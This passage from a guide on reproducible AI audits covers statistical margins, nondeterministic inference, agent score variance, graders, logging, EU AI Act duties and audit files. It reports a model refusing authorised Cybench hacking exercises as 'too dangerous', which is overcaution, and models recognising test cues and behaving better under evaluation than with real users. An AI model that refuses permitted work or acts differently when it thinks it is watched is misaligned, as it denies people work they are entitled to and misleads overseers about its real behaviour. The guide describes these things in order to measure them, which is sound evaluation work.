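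A second team with a fresh sample could get a ratio above 0.80. If the tool's long-run ratio were exactly 0.70, the chance would be about 22%. But 0.70 is only the first audit's estimate, and allowing for its uncertainty raises the chance to about 29%, because the difference between two such audits has a standard error of √2 × 0.175, or 0.247. Selecting four more women and four fewer men would be enough, because 46 women and 56 men out of 200 each give a ratio of 0.82. The two reports would then appear to contradict each other even though the tool had not changed.

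The auditors could have worked this out while planning. At the same selection rates, they would need a little over 1,300 each of men and women for an observed ratio of 0.70 to give an interval entirely below 0.80. For an 80% chance of such a result when the long-run ratio is 0.70, they would need about 2,700 of each. If the employer has only 5,200 applicants, they might do better to combine two years of data or to accept in advance that only a very low ratio will count as a failure.

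Unlike the name test, the impact ratio is also affected by any differences in experience between the men and women who apply for the same job. If the tool has a ratio of 0.70 but passes the name test, the auditors should look at what else in the CVs lowers women's scores, such as breaks in employment.

### The margin of error of a score

Many audit results are a single percentage, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 400 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 84%.

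If a second team draws its own 400 questions from the same source, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points, so the scores will be within about 5.5 points of each other 95% of the time. A second score of 76% is therefore no reason to doubt the first.

The gap between two teams' scores should be smaller if both use the same 400 questions. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests separates variation due to randomness in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. For example, a model might always get 280 of the questions right, always get 40 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 80. It would still score 80% on average, but only those 80 questions could change from run to run, so the standard error between runs would be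 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.

Auditors have to say whether their margin of error applies only to the questions in the test or to similar questions as well. Someone checking a rerun needs the margin for the test questions, but someone deciding whether to use the model usually needs the margin for similar questions, because customers won't ask the ones in the test. In 2026 NIST analyzed results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that separates the sources of variation. In many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and it also estimated each question's difficulty.

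Setting questions aside for tuning widens the margin of error. If auditors use 375 of 500 questions for tuning and compute the final score on the other 125, the standard error is twice what it would be for all 500. The simple formula also understates the standard error when questions come in groups, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

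### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so evaluators often expect the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, they can fix the *seed*, the starting point for the random numbers, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this controls only the random choice of tokens, not differences in the arithmetic.

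Those differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token. The effect on the probabilities is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

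*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how often a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

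People disagree about what changes the order of addition. A common explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same calculation on the same batch of requests always gives the same result. But the batch varies, because a server processes requests from many customers together, and it adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. An auditor's results can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

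*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the order of calculations to the way parallel calculations are scheduled. That explanation has been criticised, but the experiment is useful whichever explanation is right, because it varied the conditions that would differ between two audit teams. The researchers ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. This is an extreme case, since the competition has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation fell to 0 on the competition and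 0.1 points on the larger set.

A supplier may also replace the model without changing its name, or start running it at lower numerical precision. The Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with published scores for the same model and to investigate large discrepancies. Auditors can also send the same 50 CVs at the start and end of testing. If the scores differ by more than they do between back-to-back runs, something changed during the audit, and the results from before and after the change should not be averaged together.

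### Agents vary more

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference between runs has more steps in which to grow.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, with one model scoring from 19.8% to 25.2%.

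In two runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

The standard deviation across runs is a better guide for planning than the gap between the best and worst runs, because that gap grows with the number of runs. For one agent with an average score of 31.4%, the standard deviation was 1.0 point on the same 500 tasks, compared with the 2.1 points that the formula gives for fresh samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread on this benchmark does not apply everywhere and that evaluators need to estimate their own.

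Scores can vary far more between runs on long office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and resets that software to the same state before each run. Three runs of one agent on one task still scored between 0.000 and 0.679, where 1 is full completion. On an expense reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in every run, which is repeatable but poor.

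An average success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. It helps to also report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k*, the share that it solves every time. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. An audit of whether a model can help with a cyberattack should use *pass@k*, since an attacker can keep trying, while *pass^k* is more relevant for a system that processes benefit claims.

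### Prompts, software and computing power

Two teams may ask a model the same question and get different results because they worded or formatted it differently. Princeton University researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but were prone to fail when given reworded instructions. A second team therefore needs the exact text of each prompt, including line breaks and any examples.

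The choice of scaffold also affects scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 65.8% with Google's own Gemini CLI, according to results published by Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.6% with Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Gemini CLI. So auditors can't correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports scores for each combination of model and scaffold. It adds that some scaffolds adjust how long a model reasons in ways that an evaluator can't see or undo.

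Computing power can affect scores as much as the scaffold does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on the same test differed by 6 percentage points depending on how much computing power the agent had. If a program runs out of memory, the agent fails a task that it might have solved on a larger machine. Corrections to a test can also change scores. One combination of model and scaffold scored 12.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on version 2.0, although neither the model nor the scaffold had changed.

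When an agent uses the live web, no setting can keep the test conditions the same. Prices change, pages disappear, and a website may show different content to visitors from different countries. An agent might also find the answers to the test online. The Network recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it.

### Graders

A program can grade an answer by checking a number or running a piece of code, but a human or another language model has to grade longer answers, and both make mistakes.

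Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 80% of the time. Team A's grader rejects 5% of the acceptable answers and passes 10% of the bad ones, so the team reports 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%. Team B's grader rejects 2% of the acceptable answers and passes 20% of the bad ones, so the team reports 82.4%. The results differ by 4.4 percentage points on the same answers. More runs would make both figures more precise but would not close the gap.

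If Team A knows its grader's error rates, it can correct the score: (0.78 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.80. To estimate the rates, people have to grade a representative sample of the answers. The Network asks for such a sample whenever a language model does the grading, and says that evaluators may also compare several graders. High agreement between graders can be misleading, though, because two graders who each approve 80% of answers at random will agree on 68% of them.

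A test's official answers can also be wrong. Princeton University researchers found errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and was confident about it looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

### Remedies and what they cost

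Each remedy controls some causes of variation and leaves others alone:

| Remedy | What it controls | Cost | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version (a dated copy of the model that the supplier does not alter) | Silent updates | The supplier has to keep old versions running | Server load, hardware, filters around the model |
| Repeated runs | Chance in the answers | Ten runs cost ten times as much | The choice of questions; any mistake common to all runs |
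| Error bars | Overconfident conclusions | Little, but the audit may end without a verdict | Errors that the formula leaves out |
| Deterministic inference (always doing the arithmetic in the same order) | Batch effects | Slower answers; needs control of the server | Results on other hardware or software |
| Frozen environment (saved copies of websites, files and programs) | Changes in the agent's surroundings | Work to build and store; less realistic | The agent's own choices |
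| Grader validation | Scoring errors | Hours of human grading | Cases on which people disagree |

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference evaluators want to detect. To detect a difference of *d* points between two agents with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*² runs of each agent, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With the typical *s* of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, they need nine runs of each agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Many published improvements on such benchmarks are 2 or 3 points and come from a single run. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task.

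Past a certain point, money is better spent on new questions than on more runs. In the example with 80 uncertain questions out of 400, ten runs reduce the standard error of the score on those 400 questions from 1.1 points to 0.35. The standard error of the score as an estimate for similar questions falls only from 2.0 points to 1.7, because the extra runs repeat the same questions.

With deterministic inference, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman request. In a separate test, deterministic inference increased the time needed for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a free program for running language models. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced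 one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average.

Commercial suppliers have good reason not to offer deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, the server's total output fell by 56%, so one auditor's request would slow the service for ten other customers. Faster methods are appearing. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, fill up each batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, which gave 15–324% more output than the earlier approach. Their guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same. According to *Vosti* (2026), fixing the arithmetic is not enough either, because the server must also store earlier text and divide up long inputs consistently.

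A team that wants its result to hold on other machines can use 32-bit numbers, but this roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than using 32 bits for both. For random sampling, they recommend averaging many runs. For the model that had varied by 9 points, going from 16 runs to 64 on the 30 competition problems cut the spread between hardware set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4.

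Auditors would do better to test at the settings customers use, with several runs, and keep deterministic inference for investigating particular failures, when they need to see the same failure twice. A deterministic run shows only one of the answers customers might get, and setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation can change the result itself. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If customers use the recommended temperature, the 20.4% score misrepresents the performance they get, even if auditors can reproduce it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic testing on principle, which seems too sweeping because such tests help auditors find bugs.

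Freezing the environment involves a similar trade-off. An agent that books travel on a saved copy of an airline's website will see the same prices in every audit, but it won't see a pop-up window that the airline added after the copy was made. Limits on computing power are easier to set. Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran the tasks with far more time and memory than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

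### What each level of access allows

The auditors' access determines which of these remedies they can use:

| Access | What auditors can test | What a second team can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How answers change with the input; how often the system fails | The same queries, while the supplier still offers that version; not the server load or hidden instructions |
| Internal data, such as training data, built-in instructions, test records and token probabilities | Whether test questions were in the training data; whether the supplier scored its own tests correctly; how close a decision was | Recalculation from the same records, if the supplier kept them and shares them again |
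| Weights | The model's inner workings; what it can do after further training; its behaviour without safeguards | Almost everything about the model, from a saved copy on suitable hardware |

If the CV auditors see only the tool's outputs, they can establish that it selects fewer women, but not whether the cause is the model, the vendor's instructions to it, or the program that extracts text from the applicants' files. If the vendor also shows them the instructions and the extracted text, they may find that the program drops the second page of some CVs, which more queries would not have shown directly.

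Token probabilities would help the auditors understand unstable results. If the model gave a score of 60 a probability of 51% and a score of 61 a probability of 49%, the applicant's score depended on rounding, and the auditors can report how many applicants were in that position. With outputs alone, they would have to submit each CV many times to find out.

Auditors have the most control when they have the model's weights. They can fix the number format and the batch size, and they no longer depend on the supplier to keep an old version available. But a model on the auditors' own computers runs without the supplier's filters, built-in instructions and updates, so it may answer a dangerous question that the supplier's service would refuse. An audit of the product therefore also needs tests on that service and some proof that it runs the same model. The specification should state whether each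 result describes the auditors' copy or the supplier's service.

A second team with less access might confirm that the tool favours men but be unable to check the claim that the program dropped second pages. Auditors can help by stating in the report, for each finding, the minimum access needed to repeat the test.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when its input suggests that someone is evaluating it. The cues could be placeholder names, an implausibly tidy problem, or a demand for answers in a strict format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this change in behavior as a threat to a test's validity, because real requests are unlikely to contain such cues.

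An assistant might refuse 98% of dangerous requests in a test but only 90% of those from real users, because the test requests look like a test. A second team that sends the same requests will also get about 98%, because it has copied the cues that make them look like a test. Both teams have correctly measured the assistant's behaviour under test conditions, but anyone who relies on the figure will expect the assistant to answer one dangerous request in 50 when it actually answers one in ten.

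A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably being evaluated. The Network asks evaluators to report this next to the results and discuss how it might affect the results. Counts of these remarks give only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test because, as the Network warns, a model may recognise one without writing anything about it. The Network describes measuring this unwritten recognition as an open research problem.

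Auditors can make tests harder for the assistant to recognise by basing them on real requests, with personal details changed, and by using the same interface as customers. They can also run the test in two versions, one with obvious cues that it is a test and one without. If the assistant refuses 98% of requests in the first version and 91% in the second, the cues affect its behaviour, and the lower figure is the safer one to report. If it refuses 98% in both, it may still be recognising the test from cues that the auditors didn't notice.

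## Logs of the audited system and of the test runs

To find out whether an assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, auditors need to compare records of tests with records of real use. A *system log* is the record of events that a system produces as it runs, such as every CV that the screening tool scored last year and what the recruiter did with it. A *test transcript* is the full record of one test run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and score. The auditee usually holds the system log, and the auditors' test harness produces the transcripts.

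The CV tool's log can show how often recruiters overrule the tool, whether scores fell after an update, and how many applicants never got a score. Finding out whether a name changes a score requires a test, because no two real applicants are identical except for their names. The transcripts of the name test can also show whether the harness cut off long CVs, but not how often recruiters would overrule the scores, because no recruiter took part. Tests are also the only way to study events that have not happened yet, such as how an assistant would answer a request for help with a weapon if no customer has ever made one.

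Auditors need both the system's logs and the test logs to answer some questions. If a CV-screening tool forwards 25% of CVs in the auditors' test but 35% of real applications from the same months, the gap may be too large to be due to chance. The auditors should then check how their sample or set-up differs from real use before they report anything.

### One entry in the CV tool's log

Suppose the vendor logs one entry for each CV:

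| Field | Entry | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 10:42:07 UTC | Did the tool score this CV before or after the update on 5 March? |
| Model version | CV tool 2.1, language model of 14 January | Does last year's selection rate mix the results of two versions? |
| Input, or a reference to it | Application 20931, file stored by the employer | Would the tool give the same CV the same score again? |
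| Output | Score 58, not forwarded | What happened to this applicant, and what is the impact ratio? |
| Tool calls | Text extraction: 1 page returned out of 2 | Did the fault lie in the model or in the software around it? |
| Human override | Recruiter 3 forwarded the CV at 11:15 | Do recruiters ever disagree with the tool? |
| Error | None | Did the applicant get a low score, or no score because of a fault? |

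The model in this tool can't call other software, so the fifth row records the program that extracts the text beforehand. The program returned only one of the CV's two pages, so the score of 58 is based on half the CV. Without this row, an auditor would see a complete file, a valid score and no error, and might conclude that the tool undervalues this applicant's experience.

Auditors can sometimes fill a gap in a log from another source. If the model version is missing, they can work it out from the time of the entry and the vendor's release history, unless the vendor changed the model without announcing it. Blank fields cause more trouble, because a blank under "human override" could mean that the recruiter accepted the score or that the software doesn't record overrides. The log should therefore contain "none" when nothing happened.

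### Working backwards from the questions

Companies often collect logs for debugging or security, and auditors then find that the fields they need are missing. *AuditMAI*, by Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), is a blueprint for designing logs around the questions auditors need to answer. It calls a system auditable if an auditor can get accurate and relevant records to answer concrete questions. The designers first write down the questions, then identify the records needed to answer each one and the part of the system that produces them, and set up the collection before the system runs. For example, to measure how often recruiters overrule the CV tool, the vendor would have to make the recruiters' software write to the same log as the model.

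The blueprint came out of two research projects. In the first, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, and its staff could correct the extracted facts. The system's operators wanted to know how its average confidence in each type of fact changed over time, while the agency's legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. To answer these questions, the system had to log version numbers, times, completion states, confidence values and corrections. The second project was a platform on which small companies stored health data for research. Its operators needed to know whether the software had checked patients' consent while collecting data for a study, and outside analysts needed to know which software libraries a study had used.

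Workshops with the project partners led to four requirements:

- The designers must identify the relevant records for each phase of the system's life.
- Collection must be flexible, since the two projects involved three programming languages and at least four file formats.
- Software should collect, convert and manage the records automatically.
- People with different backgrounds must be able to analyse the records, for instance through ready-made queries.

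The third requirement rules out logging by hand, because a single run can involve many components and too many transactions for staff to write down reliably. Waltersdorfer and colleagues also blame manual collection for making most AI audits laborious and one-off. They still expect people to interpret the results.

They also oppose logging everything, which is seldom feasible, raises privacy problems, and can bury the relevant records. But a log designed around current questions may be useless for later ones. For example, a vendor who had never thought about career breaks would not have created a field for them. It is therefore sensible to keep the original CVs for at least a random sample of cases, so that auditors can search them for information the log left out.

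Existing tools such as MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments, already collect much of this information but do not help users decide which records matter. AuditMAI is only partly built, as a prototype called AuditBox. Its designers drew the requirements from their own projects and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. They had not yet evaluated the framework comprehensively.

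### Seven steps for reading transcripts

Test transcripts usually contain enough detail, but they are far too long. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a worked example using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an AI agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The agent attempted each exercise ten times, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, so the 400 attempts could have produced a billion tokens.

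The first step is to decide what the analysis is for, which here was to check whether the test had worked as intended. The analysts also collect context in this step, such as the model's settings, tools and instructions. In the second step, they put the transcripts into a database in a common format, leaving out empty and incomplete runs. They should keep a list of the runs they leave out, because a run that broke off halfway may be evidence of the kind of fault they are looking for.

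The third step, which people are often tempted to skip, is to read some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling short and long runs, passes and failures, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. The agent scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, and in several low-scoring runs it had refused key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals worded differently.

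The analysts could then take the fourth step and narrow their question from whether the test had worked to whether refusals explained the failures. They also listed the signs of a refusal, including indirect ones such as drifting off topic.

The fifth step is to build a *scanner*, a program that looks for a pattern in every transcript. This scanner was a language model given written definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. At first it sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the attempt, so its instructions had to mark more clearly where the transcript began and ended. Scanners also sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Requiring them to explain their answers and cite the relevant passage makes such mistakes rarer and easier to catch.

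The sixth step is to validate the scanner against human judgement, and the seventh is to use its results, for example by comparing refusal rates between models or rerunning the attempts in which the agent refused.

### Checking the scanner

People validate a scanner as they would a grader, by labelling a sample of transcripts themselves and comparing the results. The sample should include every category, cases where the scanner's confidence was low, and transcripts in which it found nothing, since otherwise nobody would notice what it misses. Ideally, the human raters don't see the scanner's results before labelling. One careful person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed, but judging whether an answer is harmful needs several raters and a measure of their agreement.

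Accuracy alone can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a refusal. The scanner finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. It classifies about 99% of the transcripts correctly, but more than half of its 194 flags are false. Analysts therefore report *precision*, the share of flags that are correct (here 49%), and *recall*, the share of real cases found (95%). The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.65.

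The mix of cases in the validation sample also affects these figures. With 100 refusals and 100 other transcripts, the same scanner would raise about one false alarm, and its F1 score would be 0.97. Anyone who reports an F1 score therefore has to state how common the behaviour is in both the sample and the full set.

The Cybench scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time, but a second team would struggle to reproduce these results from the published account. The account names GPT-5 as the scanner being validated but gives scores for Sonnet 4. It describes the validation set as a quarter of the data, which would be about 312 of the 1,247 transcripts in the database, but gives its size as 400. One researcher did the labelling. After reviewing the results, the team widened the definition of avoidance to include agents that gave up and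 called the exercise unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a fairer test, for the same reason that auditors should not tune a prompt on the questions whose results they report.

A scanner needs to be validated again when its underlying model changes, because another model may interpret the same definitions differently. Dubois and colleagues list several open questions, including how large a validation set should be, how much a scanner's results vary between runs on the same transcripts, and how much worse it performs as transcripts get longer. Until there are answers, auditors who rely on a scanner should keep its definitions, instructions, model version and labelled sample, and run it more than once.

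### Faults that a score hides

From the Cybench score alone, a reader might have concluded that the agent was bad at hacking. Suppose it solved 120 of the 400 exercises, or 30%, and the transcripts show that it refused in 100 of the runs it failed. It therefore solved 120 of the 300 exercises it attempted, or 40%. The 30% figure describes what an ordinary user would get. It is too low as an estimate of what the agent could do if an attacker talked it out of refusing, but 40% may be too high, because the agent may have refused the hardest exercises most often. Rerunning the 100 refused exercises with different instructions would give a better estimate.

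Transcripts can reveal faults in the test itself. An agent may fail because a program it needs is not installed, which appears in the transcript as "command not found", or because a website asks it to prove that it is human. A fault can also raise the score, as when an agent looks up the answer online or finds the hidden text where the designers left it by mistake. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated.

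### Setting a companion's claims against its records

Auditors can also use logs to check people's beliefs about a system or the system's statements about itself. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) did both in *Where the Evidence Lives*, an audit of Lita, an AI companion they had built. Nine of their colleagues chatted with Lita in Japanese for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes on its own changes. When a new observation or note resembled an old one, the program was supposed to merge the two and raise its confidence in the result.

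The auditors compared the users' ratings with the logs of everything Lita had written to memory and with its source code. Each claim could come out as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and an unresolved claim had to come with a reason. The percentages in the second column are positions on the rating scale:

| Claim | Users' view | Logs and code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages it started, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
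| It remembers past conversations | 67% | Kept all 253 facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| It understands users' interests | 50% | Discarded 296 of 402 observations and never merged any | Planned mechanism never ran; understanding by another route unresolved |
| Conversations have changed it | 1 of 9 agreed | Never merged any of its 184 notes about itself | Planned mechanism never ran; change by another route unresolved |
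| It finds meaning in small things | 81% | Not audited | Unresolved, as the auditors had no way to measure it |

In the logs, the confidence value of every observation and note had stayed at its starting value of 0.3. The cause was in the source code. To decide whether two entries were alike, the program split them into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word, and no two entries could match. Users could ask Lita to list what it had stored about them, but the list showed only the current contents, with no sign that anything had been discarded.

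Ikeda and Ishikawa point out that the program kept the smallest share of observations for the most talkative user, 12 of 61, compared with 10 of 15 for the least talkative. Some of that difference would probably remain even if the program worked, because it stores at most 12 observations per user and the most talkative user had reached that limit.

The two "unresolved" entries for interests and change are a good example of how to report incomplete evidence. Lita still used the 106 observations it had kept, so it may have understood its users a little, but the records don't show whether it did. It would therefore have been wrong to report that the logs disproved the two claims.

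A second team with the logs could recount the writes and merges and should get exactly the same numbers, but it would find it harder to repeat the auditors' estimate of what a working program would have done. A language model judged about a quarter of the 184 notes redundant. When two people applied the same written definition to 100 pairs of notes, they agreed on only 58, hardly more than expected by chance, and using their judgements instead raised the estimate to between 38% and 63%. The study was also limited because the auditors were checking their own product and the users were their colleagues. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody could check whether the users whose observations Lita discarded were the ones who felt least understood.

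### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specify which data other systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute notes in *Record keeping*.

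*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies yet. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2025, and most of the remaining rules since August 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. If auditors now find that a CV-screening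 tool keeps no logs, they can't report a breach of Article 12, but they can make logging one of their own audit criteria.

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems internationally, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it, is meant to show companies how to comply with the Act. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises the drafts. Under the international draft, a system logs events during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, and records error details, times, the components involved and, where privacy permits, the user. The draft does not impose a fixed format, so auditors could need different software to compare logs from two vendors that both follow it.

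*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. By October, the only finished standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance with the Act was one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave vendors of CV tools less than six months before their duties begin.

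### What logs leave out

A busy system produces more events than its owner may want to store. Even with only ten users, including one of its developers, Lita generated 57,038 candidate thoughts to send 441 unprompted messages. Companies can save space by keeping the unusual events and a sample of the rest, but then they have to record the sampling rate. Suppose the CV vendor keeps every score that a recruiter overruled and one in 100 of the others. If the log contains 50 overruled scores and 200 others, recruiters appear to overrule the tool 20% of the time. But the 200 represent 20,000 scores, so the true rate is about 0.25%.

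Privacy rules can make an audit harder to reproduce. Because a CV contains personal information, a vendor may log only a reference to the employer's file, and once the employer deletes that file, nobody can score the CV again. A vendor could also lawfully delete the logs from the first half of the year before an annual audit begins. During scoping, auditors should ask the auditee to keep the logs the audit will need, or agree on a sample that both sides may lawfully keep until any second team has finished reproducing the audit.

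Logs can leave out events even when nobody intends to deceive. If the software writes an entry only after it has scored a CV, the log will not include the CVs it failed to score. Auditors can catch this by comparing the log with a count from another source. If the employer's recruitment system received 5,200 applications and the log has 5,050 entries, the auditors need to find the other 150 before they calculate a selection rate. Protecting a log against later alteration doesn't help with events that nobody recorded.

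Ordinary technical logs can also leave out who checked or made a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check or decide. It proposes also logging each handover of authority, each act of human oversight and who made the final decision, using an invented hiring process as an example. This would improve the CV tool's log, which shows that a recruiter forwarded application 20931 but not who would have been responsible for rejecting it. Even then, an entry that a recruiter "reviewed" a CV at 11:15 may only mean that the recruiter clicked a button.

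The cause of an output is even harder to find in a log. If the tool gave an applicant 58, the logged reasoning may refer to a two-year break in employment, but it may not include everything that affected the score. With Lita, the auditors could find the cause by reading the source code, because the faulty part was an ordinary program. For a language model, auditors need to run a test, such as scoring the logged CV again with and without the break.

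## The auditors' own record and the report

If the auditors of the CV-screening tool score a thousand CVs with and without a career break, the transcripts will contain every score, but they won't show why the auditors chose a two-year break, who checked the arithmetic, or whether a colleague thought the comparison was unfair. That information belongs in the *audit file*, the auditors' own record of what they did, saw, decided and concluded. AI auditors have few rules for keeping one, but financial auditors have detailed rules that transfer fairly well.

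### The experienced-auditor rule

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit documentation, tells auditors to write for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the audit". This reader must be able to understand from the file alone what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what they found, what they concluded on the important matters, and the judgements behind those conclusions. *AS 1215*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets much the same test. The PCAOB took the idea from the rules for auditing the US government.

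An experienced auditor in this sense has worked on audits and has a reasonable understanding of audit methods, the applicable rules and the client's industry. The file therefore doesn't need to explain what an invoice is, but it must include anything the auditors learned only by being there. They can clarify the file orally, but an oral explanation doesn't count as support by itself. A checklist with initials beside each step isn't enough either, because each step needs papers to back it up.

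The standard also lists particular things to record, and most have an obvious equivalent in an AI audit:

| What financial auditors must record | Example from the CV audit |
|---|---|
| Which items they tested | Application numbers of the CVs; version and settings of the tool |
| Who did the work, and when they finished | Auditor A, 9 April |
| Who reviewed it, when, and how much of it | Auditor B recalculated the totals and read 20 pairs of CVs |
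| Discussions of important matters | Call with the vendor's lead engineer on 4 March, and who else was present |
| Information that conflicts with the conclusion, and how they dealt with it | The vendor's own test, which found almost no effect |
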